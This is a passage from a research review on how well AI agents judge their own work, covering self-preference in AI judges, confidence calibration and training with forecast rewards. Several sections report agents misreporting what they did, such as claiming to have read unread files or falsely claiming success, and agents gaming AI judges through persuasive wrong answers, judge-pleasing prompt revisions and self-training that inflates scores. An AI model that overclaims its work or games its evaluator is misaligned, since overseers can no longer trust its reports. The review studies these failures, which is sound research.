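Tests for self-attribution bias compare ratings of the same action presented in different ways. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote over text from other sources, even when neither is labelled with its author. It matters most when a judge compares its own outputs with those of other models. In a self-rewarding loop, all the candidate answers come from one model, so a preference for that model's text can't favour one answer over another.

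According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and tended to favour them. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, and further training strengthened both the recognition and the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models scoring outputs against written criteria showed a stronger bias towards outputs they identified as their own.

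The same study tested a simpler explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. When the comparison included only highly predictable text, the judges still favoured their own outputs on programming tasks, but very little of this preference remained on medical questions.

The main objection to treating self-preference as bias is that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for their true quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 6. If the gold judgements also give the judge's own answers an average of 8, the two-point gap doesn't show that the judge overrates its own work.

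This correction doesn't account for how lenient a judge is when it scores answers one at a time. A judge that gives every answer one point too many will overrate its own work by a point, even if it doesn't favour itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controlled for both quality and the judge's general severity, and the remaining self-preference was not statistically significant. However, its judges were rating selections they had made, which lacked the stylistic clues that help a model recognise its own prose, so the result may not apply to ordinary text. Labels saying who had made a selection did change the scores in this study, but labels made little difference to Khullar and colleagues' patch ratings, so their effect may depend on the task.

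*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a finding by Chen and colleagues that helps reconcile the two sides. Self-preference is mostly justified, because models that write better answers are also better judges, but it does harm when the model's own answer is wrong, which is when an agent most needs an accurate verdict. The bias can also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured outputs from their own model family, so a sister model may not be a neutral reviewer.

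Kaddour and colleagues checked whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence in their study. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, which they interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks, so better patches could account for much of the difference. Because all four averages were too high, self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

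### Have newer models improved?

The models in the Kaddour and Khullar studies date from 2025 or earlier. Test results for later models vary widely depending on how easily the agent can see whether it has succeeded.

The best results come from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *AutoformBench* (2026) asked models to translate advanced mathematics into Lean and recorded whether they reported success. Of 2,969 reports, 2,959 matched the official verdict, and the other ten were false claims of success. An agent working in Lean can normally run the proof checker itself, so it has little need to estimate whether its work is correct.

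In Lyu, Jiang and colleagues' *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to control a two-armed robot in a simulator. They ended each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded, judging from camera images and other feedback. The figures below cover the failed attempts of two models, one of which ran in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, shared harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
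|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Attempt hit a limit before any report | 3 | 11 | 18 |

When a failed attempt ended with a report, Astra recognised the failure 82% of the time. Opus 5 did so 52% of the time in either harness. Both nearly always recognised success when they gave a report.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in a household simulator. Each model predicted which parts of a task it would complete, and afterwards said which parts it had completed. The researchers also interfered with some of the actions, for example by making the agent drop an object. Every model was more accurate after the task than before it, but the models still generally overestimated what they had done. In one case, an agent dropped a piece of bread it was supposed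 to eat, saw that its hand was empty and inferred that it had eaten the bread, even though the bread was in plain view on the floor.

The models' confidence helped separate right assessments from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86 after the task. An agent that correctly reports a failure counts as right here, so these figures don't measure how well confidence separates successful tasks from failed ones, and they aren't comparable with the figures for coding patches.

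### Code that looks finished

Agents have more difficulty judging their own software when they can't see the tests that determine whether it works. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents usually submitted their work once it passed their own tests, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. On average, 51% of sequences ended with a program that passed all the hidden tests.

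The researchers then had each model review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests but did not know who had written the code. Overall, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

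This was a demanding test, because agents had already submitted every wrong implementation as complete. Only about a tenth of the code was the reviewer's own, so the experiment mostly measures how well models judge one another. But a test with fewer failures can make agents look better at judging their own work than they are. When the existing code was sound, the agents completed roughly 95% of requests, so an agent that always reported success would be right about 95% of the time without recognising any failures.

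A further experiment suggests that the agents could have fixed some of the mistakes they missed if they had known something was wrong. When told only that verification had failed, and not why, they repaired a third to a half of their failed requests in one attempt.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar lean towards acceptance. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches from other agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 59% of reviews and rejected correct ones in 9%. More effort helped, with Opus 5.5 accepting 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. However, for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of these acceptances may have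 been reasonable. Two of the authors work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way.

### Does a low self-score show better judgement?

Agents can also score their own work. In preliminary experiments for Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with the percentage of hidden tests passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

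The apparent change from overconfidence to caution could come from a simpler habit of giving about the same score every time. Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and Opus 5 about 97%. A model that always gave itself 85, without examining its work at all, would overrate itself by 20 points at Opus 4.8's pass rate and underrate itself by 12 at Opus 5's. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did rate themselves lower when their work went badly, but not nearly low enough. On one very difficult program, both gave themselves about 70, when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

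### Misjudging and misreporting

So far, this report has treated a wrong answer as a wrong judgement, but an agent's report can also be wrong when the agent has the facts it needs. If an agent's tests miss a bug and it tells the user that the program works, it has misjudged the program. An agent that tells the user all tests passed when its log shows a failing test has misreported the results. Better judgement would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

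In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied reports that required very little judgement. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe what they had covered. They then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file, and every set was small enough for the model to read in full.

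Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent reported that it had read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents admitted the gap in only about a fifth. Those that falsely claimed to have read everything missed deliberately planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

These reports were misleading, but they may not have been deliberate. An agent may lose track of which files it has opened during a long task, even though the record is still available to it. The false claims of success in the robot tests could also be either honest mistakes or deliberate, as could the high probabilities that models give for their own patches. To tell whether an agent misjudged its work or misreported it, researchers need evidence of what it had concluded before it answered the user,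 such as its written reasoning or, as some have tried, signals from inside the model.

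## Can agents be trained to judge their decisions more accurately?

Some of the overconfidence in finished models seems to come from training on preferences, because models are often better calibrated before it than after. Other kinds of training may be able to improve their forecasts. The most direct approach is to reward an agent for accurate forecasts, but researchers have also trained agents to recognise good actions and to reproduce an AI's verdicts on the agents' work.

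### What preference training does to confidence

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters, which had learned only to predict text. On questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models looked miscalibrated, but dividing the log-odds by a constant, called a temperature, made them fairly well calibrated again on several tests. With a temperature of 2, for example, a 95% preference for one of two options becomes 81%. The feedback training had probably made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. However, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a temperature fitted to one set of questions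 may not suit another.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after further training on preferences with DPO. The paper measured confidence as the total probability a model gives to all answers with the same meaning, not as a number the model states. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

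That DPO version learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, so this is a before-and-after test of AI feedback. The paper attributes the result to DPO's objective, which doesn't penalise inaccurate probabilities, whereas predicting text and imitating examples both do. This would be equally true with labels from people, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were at fault. Llama 2's chat version, which learned from human preferences, also has problems. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version was well calibrated, while the chat version was more sensitive to how a question was worded.

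Preference training also affects the confidence that models state in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training with PPO or DPO, but nearly all were high afterward.

To find a cause, the researchers showed reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, even when the answer was poor. A policy trained with these reward models can therefore raise its score by stating higher confidence, without improving its answers.

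*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary wording. A reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The people who labelled the preference data also disliked doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty, so the penalty for doubt may have started with their labels.

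Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

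Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A model that states 90% confidence gains an extra 0.8 points if its answer scores one point above average, and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a confident mistake that the reward model scores above average still earns the bonus.

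Outcome rewards can make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct mathematics answers. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became too confident even when it was wrong. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it provides no incentive for that confidence to be accurate. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from such a reward and has to be trained for.

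### Rewarding honest forecasts

A simple way to train for it is to turn the Brier score into a reward. If an agent states a chance of success $c$, and the result $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward is

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Suppose the true chance is 0.3. An agent that reports 0.3 earns 0.51 when it succeeds and 0.91 when it fails, which averages $0.3 \times 0.51 + 0.7 \times 0.91 = 0.79$. An agent that reports 0.9 earns 0.99 when it succeeds but only 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.43. In general, with a true chance $p$, the average reward is

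$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The agent can change only the last term, which is smallest when $c = p$. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

Some sensible-looking rewards are not proper. With $1 - |c - Y|$, the agent in the example would average 0.58 by reporting 0.3 and 0.70 by reporting 0, so training would push its forecasts to the extremes. Proper rules can also penalise equally large errors differently. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that are highest for honest forecasts but have a bias towards overconfidence. With the family's parameter $k$ set to 10 and a true chance of 50%, forecasting 70% lowers the average reward by 37% less than forecasting 30% does. Training with this reward therefore corrects overconfidence less strongly than underconfidence.

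Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence $q$. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer, its reward is

$$Y - (q - Y)^2$$

The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, an honest forecast earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. An obviously wrong answer given with a confidence of zero would earn nothing, even though the forecast would be perfect.

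This argument doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of about −0.31, even with an honest forecast. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded rule avoids this problem if it is scaled properly.

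The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on six other datasets.

| | Base model | Correctness reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
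| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The results in the middle column look like those of a model that states 100% confidence almost every time. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE would equal its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The correctness reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA only because more answers were right. RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy and much better forecasts, although its ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large.

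The researchers also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA, almost as good as RLCR's, but only 0.58 elsewhere. RLCR may have done better because a model that judges its own answers can use what it worked out while answering.

Two later methods change how training uses the model's forecast. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that stated confidence tends to collapse to a few values, so its method reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) compares outputs that already perform well and gives more weight to those whose quality the model judged accurately.

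### Forecasting the result of a whole task

RLCR scores a forecast about a single answer, but an agent that takes dozens of actions needs to forecast whether the whole attempt will succeed. In October 2026, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in three text simulators: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the task. After the attempt ended, the Brier reward compared each forecast with the final result. The training involved no AI judge or opponent.

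The first experiments were offline, meaning that the model learned from recorded attempts and did not act on its own choices. AUROC rose in all three simulators, but a simple baseline did about as well:

| AUROC for eventual success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| After training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
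| After training, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The baseline doesn't use the agent's forecast. It works largely because successful attempts usually end earlier than failed ones, so most late steps come from failures. An agent could therefore get a high AUROC just by lowering its forecast as time passed. The last row shows the results after removing what step number and output length can predict. These adjusted figures are lower, especially in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but before training they were close to chance (0.534, 0.479 and 0.509). This means training taught the agent something beyond how long an attempt had lasted.

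On WebShop, Hathidara also compared six rewards for forecasting, which gave AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882. Training without a forecasting reward gave only 0.559, partly because only 56% of outputs then contained a readable forecast, and the analysis counted the rest as forecasts of 50%. The absolute-error reward, which is not a proper scoring rule, reached 0.839. This doesn't mean that its probabilities were accurate, because extreme forecasts can still rank attempts well.

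In the second set of experiments, the agent acted in ALFWorld and learned online from its own attempts. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but because failed attempts lasted longer, only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. The agent's average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Predicting 5.7% at every step would have given a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

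Considering only the first three steps of each attempt removes most of the advantage of counting steps. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The forecasts were also useful for deciding when to trust the agent. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. In ALFWorld, the agent became better at forecasting its results but completed no more tasks than before.

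### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC for the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change in any version. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training, so the comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks and could have missed a modest improvement.

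The gain came mostly from recognising hard tasks, and it appeared from the first step. AUROC for the first forecast, which the agent gave before seeing the effect of any action, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But in its first forecasts, the agent could not distinguish attempts that would succeed from attempts at the same task that would fail.

The training method helps explain this. The agent makes six attempts at each task, which form one GRPO group. If all six fail, a first-step forecast of a 20% chance of success scores 0.96 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.64, so training favours the lower forecast for that task. If all six succeed, training favours higher forecasts. Neither kind of group shows how a failing attempt differs from a successful one. The agent needs that contrast to notice when a particular attempt is going wrong, and only groups with mixed results contain it.

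A game-playing agent that had learned only to recognise hard opponents could decide which games to enter but not when to change its plan during a game.

Results in TextWorld were more encouraging. AUROC within the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, although the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Since every attempt at a task starts from the same position, the first-step gain must come from the first action the agent chose. The agent also completed 26% of tasks, up from 15%. Each online version was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the difference between the simulators would persist across repeated runs.

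### Choosing between an expert's action and one's own

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained agents to judge individual actions. Their method, ACT, starts from records of experts completing tasks:

1. At each step of a record, the untrained model proposes its own action. If it matches the expert's, the researchers discard it.
2. The model sees the two actions in random order, reasons about them and picks one.
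3. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action. In simulators that list the valid actions, it earns 0.1 for another valid action. The reward ignores the reasoning.

The model then learns to imitate the expert's actions, and in the full version it also goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on the tasks. At test time it acts without comparing options. In ALFWorld, the expert was a trained AI agent, so the labels are a form of AI feedback, while in WebShop people provided the expert actions.

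Across two models and three simulators, adding ACT raised scores by an average of 5.9 points over imitation alone and 4.1 points over imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-8B include a check on whether extra training alone would have been enough:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
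| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The first two columns show success rates. ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, is scored out of 100. Longer imitation training helped nearly as much as ACT in WebShop but made little difference in ScienceWorld, where ACT helped most.

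Most of the study measures how well agents complete tasks, but one experiment tested their judgement. On 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions that were not in the training data, training raised the share of correct choices from 45% to 86.5%. The trained model was also harder to mislead. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action into its reasoning, it chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model.

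This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's choices between actions, but it has limits. The test counted an action as correct only if it matched the expert's, and a task may allow several equally good next steps. Every wrong option came from the untrained model, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise the style of an expert's actions. The researchers ran the test straight after the ACT stage and did not repeat it after imitation and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the finished agents kept all of this judgement.

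An agent that chooses well between two actions may still fail to detect when both are bad. One published example suggests a broader benefit from training, however. A fully trained agent tried twice to put a spoon on a dining table, and nothing happened. It then inferred that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. An agent trained only by imitation, facing a similar failure, repeated the same action for more than 30 steps. But these are selected examples, and the study did not ask agents to predict their success.

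### Learning to predict an AI judge

Final results and expert actions are not available for every task. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the five scores an AI judge, GPT-5.4, would give each of their answers to open-ended questions. Each score rated a different quality, such as correctness or helpfulness, from 0 to 9.

Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that the judge scores highly and for accurate predictions of the judge's scores. In the second, the researchers replace the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores and train the model only on those scores, not on the answers. Fifteen rounds used just 160 different prompts.

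Zhang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean closeness to the judge's scores, not agreement between probabilities and results:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{9}\right)^2$$

On this scale, Qwen3-4B's base model already scored 0.63 on one test before any such training, and the method raised this to 0.73. This means the typical error fell from roughly 1.8 points to roughly 1.3. The predictions also moved closer to the scores of two judges not used in the training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the model had learned more than the quirks of GPT-5.4's scoring.

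The calibration reward is weak because it compares the model's predictions with the judge's scores, which can be wrong. Suppose an answer is wrong but persuasive, and the judge scores it 8 on every criterion. A model that predicts these scores earns the full calibration reward of 1, while a model that detects the mistake and predicts 2 on every criterion earns 0.11. Training therefore penalises the model for detecting an error that the judge missed. The Brier reward in Hathidara's experiments favours detecting the error, because it depends on whether the agent succeeded.

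Testing with other AI judges can't rule this out, since they may make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement between AI judges, not with people, and that the results may reflect the judges' biases. The problem is similar to that of self-rewarding loops, except that here the errors come from another model.

The judge's score is the right thing to predict when the judge decides the result, as in some debates. Even then, a debater that predicts the verdict accurately may not know which side has the better argument.

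### Learning from written criticism

A score contains little information about what went wrong. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, gave agents written criticism of their own mistakes. The agents handled airline and retail customer service in the τ²-Bench benchmark and shopped in WebShop. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step of their recorded attempts. For each wrong step, it explained the mistake and gave a better action. The agents then learned to write the explanation and the correction.

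This raised task success by 8.4 points on average across eight combinations of model and environment, compared with training on the corrected actions alone. For one small model on WebShop, success rose from 32% to 59%. Training on explanations alone also beat training on corrections alone in all eight cases, when both methods showed the model the mistake.

The expert needed to know more than the agent. In the customer service tasks, it could see the reference solution and the marking criteria. Without this information, the trained agents' success rates fell by 7.5 points on average. With it, Gemma 4 31B improved even when it criticised its own attempts, from 65% to 69% in customer service and from 53% to 61% on WebShop. This doesn't show that it could have found its mistakes without that help.

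Zeng and colleagues did not measure whether the agents became better judges. The training examples also do not require an agent to decide whether it has made a mistake, because it is told that its last action was wrong before it writes its explanation. The higher success rates suggest that explaining mistakes helps an agent avoid them, which is useful but is a different skill from recognising them.

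### Reading success from inside the model

An agent's internal activity may contain information about its chances of success that the agent doesn't report. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a probe is a small separate model trained to predict something from them. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used probes to predict whether coding agents had completed tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. The agents received no extra training.

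Mammen and colleagues' most successful probe takes the numbers from the model's final layer at the end of each action, averages them over the attempt and estimates the chance of success. Across three models and three kinds of task, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Estimates based on the probabilities of the words the agents wrote had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.70. A more elaborate method that tracked how those probabilities changed during an attempt reached 0.58 to 0.80, and the probe beat it in eight of nine cases. They did not compare the probe with the agents' own stated confidence.

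Probes don't always work this well. Damani and colleagues tried a simple probe on their model trained for correctness, and the probe's AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.55.

Mammen and colleagues' probe might mainly detect hard tasks, as Hathidara's agent did. They recorded one attempt per task, so they could not compare successes and failures at the same task. The probe also averages over the whole attempt, so the results don't show how early it could give a warning.

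Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in 2022, when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before attempting it. The models could partly predict their success on new kinds of question, but those predictions were poorly calibrated. To check whether the models were only learning which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. General difficulty would not explain this advantage, so at least a small part of the prediction depended on what that particular model knew.

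## What happens when an agent is trained to satisfy an AI judge?

An agent can earn a high reward from an AI judge by doing good work or by producing bad work that the judge wrongly accepts, and training encourages both. The judge's mistakes therefore matter more in training than in an ordinary test, where the outputs don't change in response to the verdicts. The evidence comes from essays, factual questions, mathematics and programming, none of which involves an opponent.

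### How a rare error becomes a target

Suppose an agent answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time. Another 5% of its answers are wrong but persuasive, and the other 85% are obviously wrong. A judge gives obvious errors the lowest scores, correct answers higher ones, and persuasive errors the highest of all. If the agent writes several answers and submits the one with the top score, a method called best-of-n sampling, the result depends on how many it writes:

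| Answers to choose from | Submits a correct answer | Submits a persuasive error | Submits an obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 16 | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

When the agent picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, it is right four times as often as when it has only one. When it picks from 64, it is right less often than with only one, although the judge's average score has risen all the way. The judge's standards are the same throughout, but its mistake affects one answer in 20 without selection and nearly all the answers picked from 64, because the mistake produces high scores. Reinforcement learning and DPO can have the same effect by making high-scoring answers more probable.

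As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the agent doesn't need to know about the judge's weakness for any of this to happen. Not every error is exploitable, though. If an error raises all scores equally, the best answer still scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's score went on rising. With best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

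$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it began at twice that distance.

Random noise explains part of the shortfall. If a score is the sum of true quality and noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and noise that raised their scores. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in true quality. But this kind of noise can't make true quality fall as scores rise, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. True quality falls only if errors are concentrated among the high scores, as with the persuasive answers in the table.

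More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and $K$ is the divergence that training allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore supports a gain only about 1.4 times as large. Letting the policy move much further than $\log M$ adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

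### Inflated scores without any training

Scores can inflate even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Human readers scored every version against the same criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round.

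A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the model could judge more fairly. The inflation was clear when author and judge could see the same earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. This fits the later finding by Khullar and colleagues that models can be more lenient towards their own work in the conversation where they produced it. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and its essays were still improving at the end, according to the readers.

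A flaw in an agent's standing instructions affects every later task, whereas an essay affects only one conversation. Wahi describes an agent that revised its own prompt to satisfy a judge of written explanations. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar revision that wrapped every explanation in stock phrases. The judge in that case had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers used to tune it, but agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 software repositories.

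### More convincing answers to school mathematics

The July 2026 study *More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows what can happen when a model is trained on its own verdicts. The paper calls this self-play, although the model has no opponent and only judges its own answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Each training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO) combined an answer it accepted with one it rejected.

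A program compared the final answers with the answer key. The judge and the policy never saw the results of this check, and training didn't use them, so the policy could learn to pass it only by answering correctly. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers to 1,319 test questions that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct went from 0.21 to 0.20.

To test whether DPO itself caused the inflation, the study repeated the training with the answer key in place of the judge. Accuracy rose by about 0.03, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval.

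On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The wrong answers that the frozen copy accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

This also tests the model's self-evaluation before and after training. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. On the full test set, the model's AUROC on its own answers fell from about 0.66 to 0.53, close to chance, as it learned to make the kind of mistake it could not detect.

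### The gap between the verdicts and the truth

A short calculation shows how accuracy and the judge's errors combine. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-m$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

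Subtracting the true accuracy $a$ leaves the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

Before training, the model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of about 0.036. The gap was

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.51$$

After training, with an accuracy of 0.202, a false-positive rate of 0.906 and a false-negative rate of about 0.035, it was

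$$0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035 = 0.72$$

The paper reports an average gap of 0.74 over three runs. The calculation gives a slightly lower figure because it uses error rates from a single run. Training added roughly 0.23 to the gap. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers and most answers were wrong.

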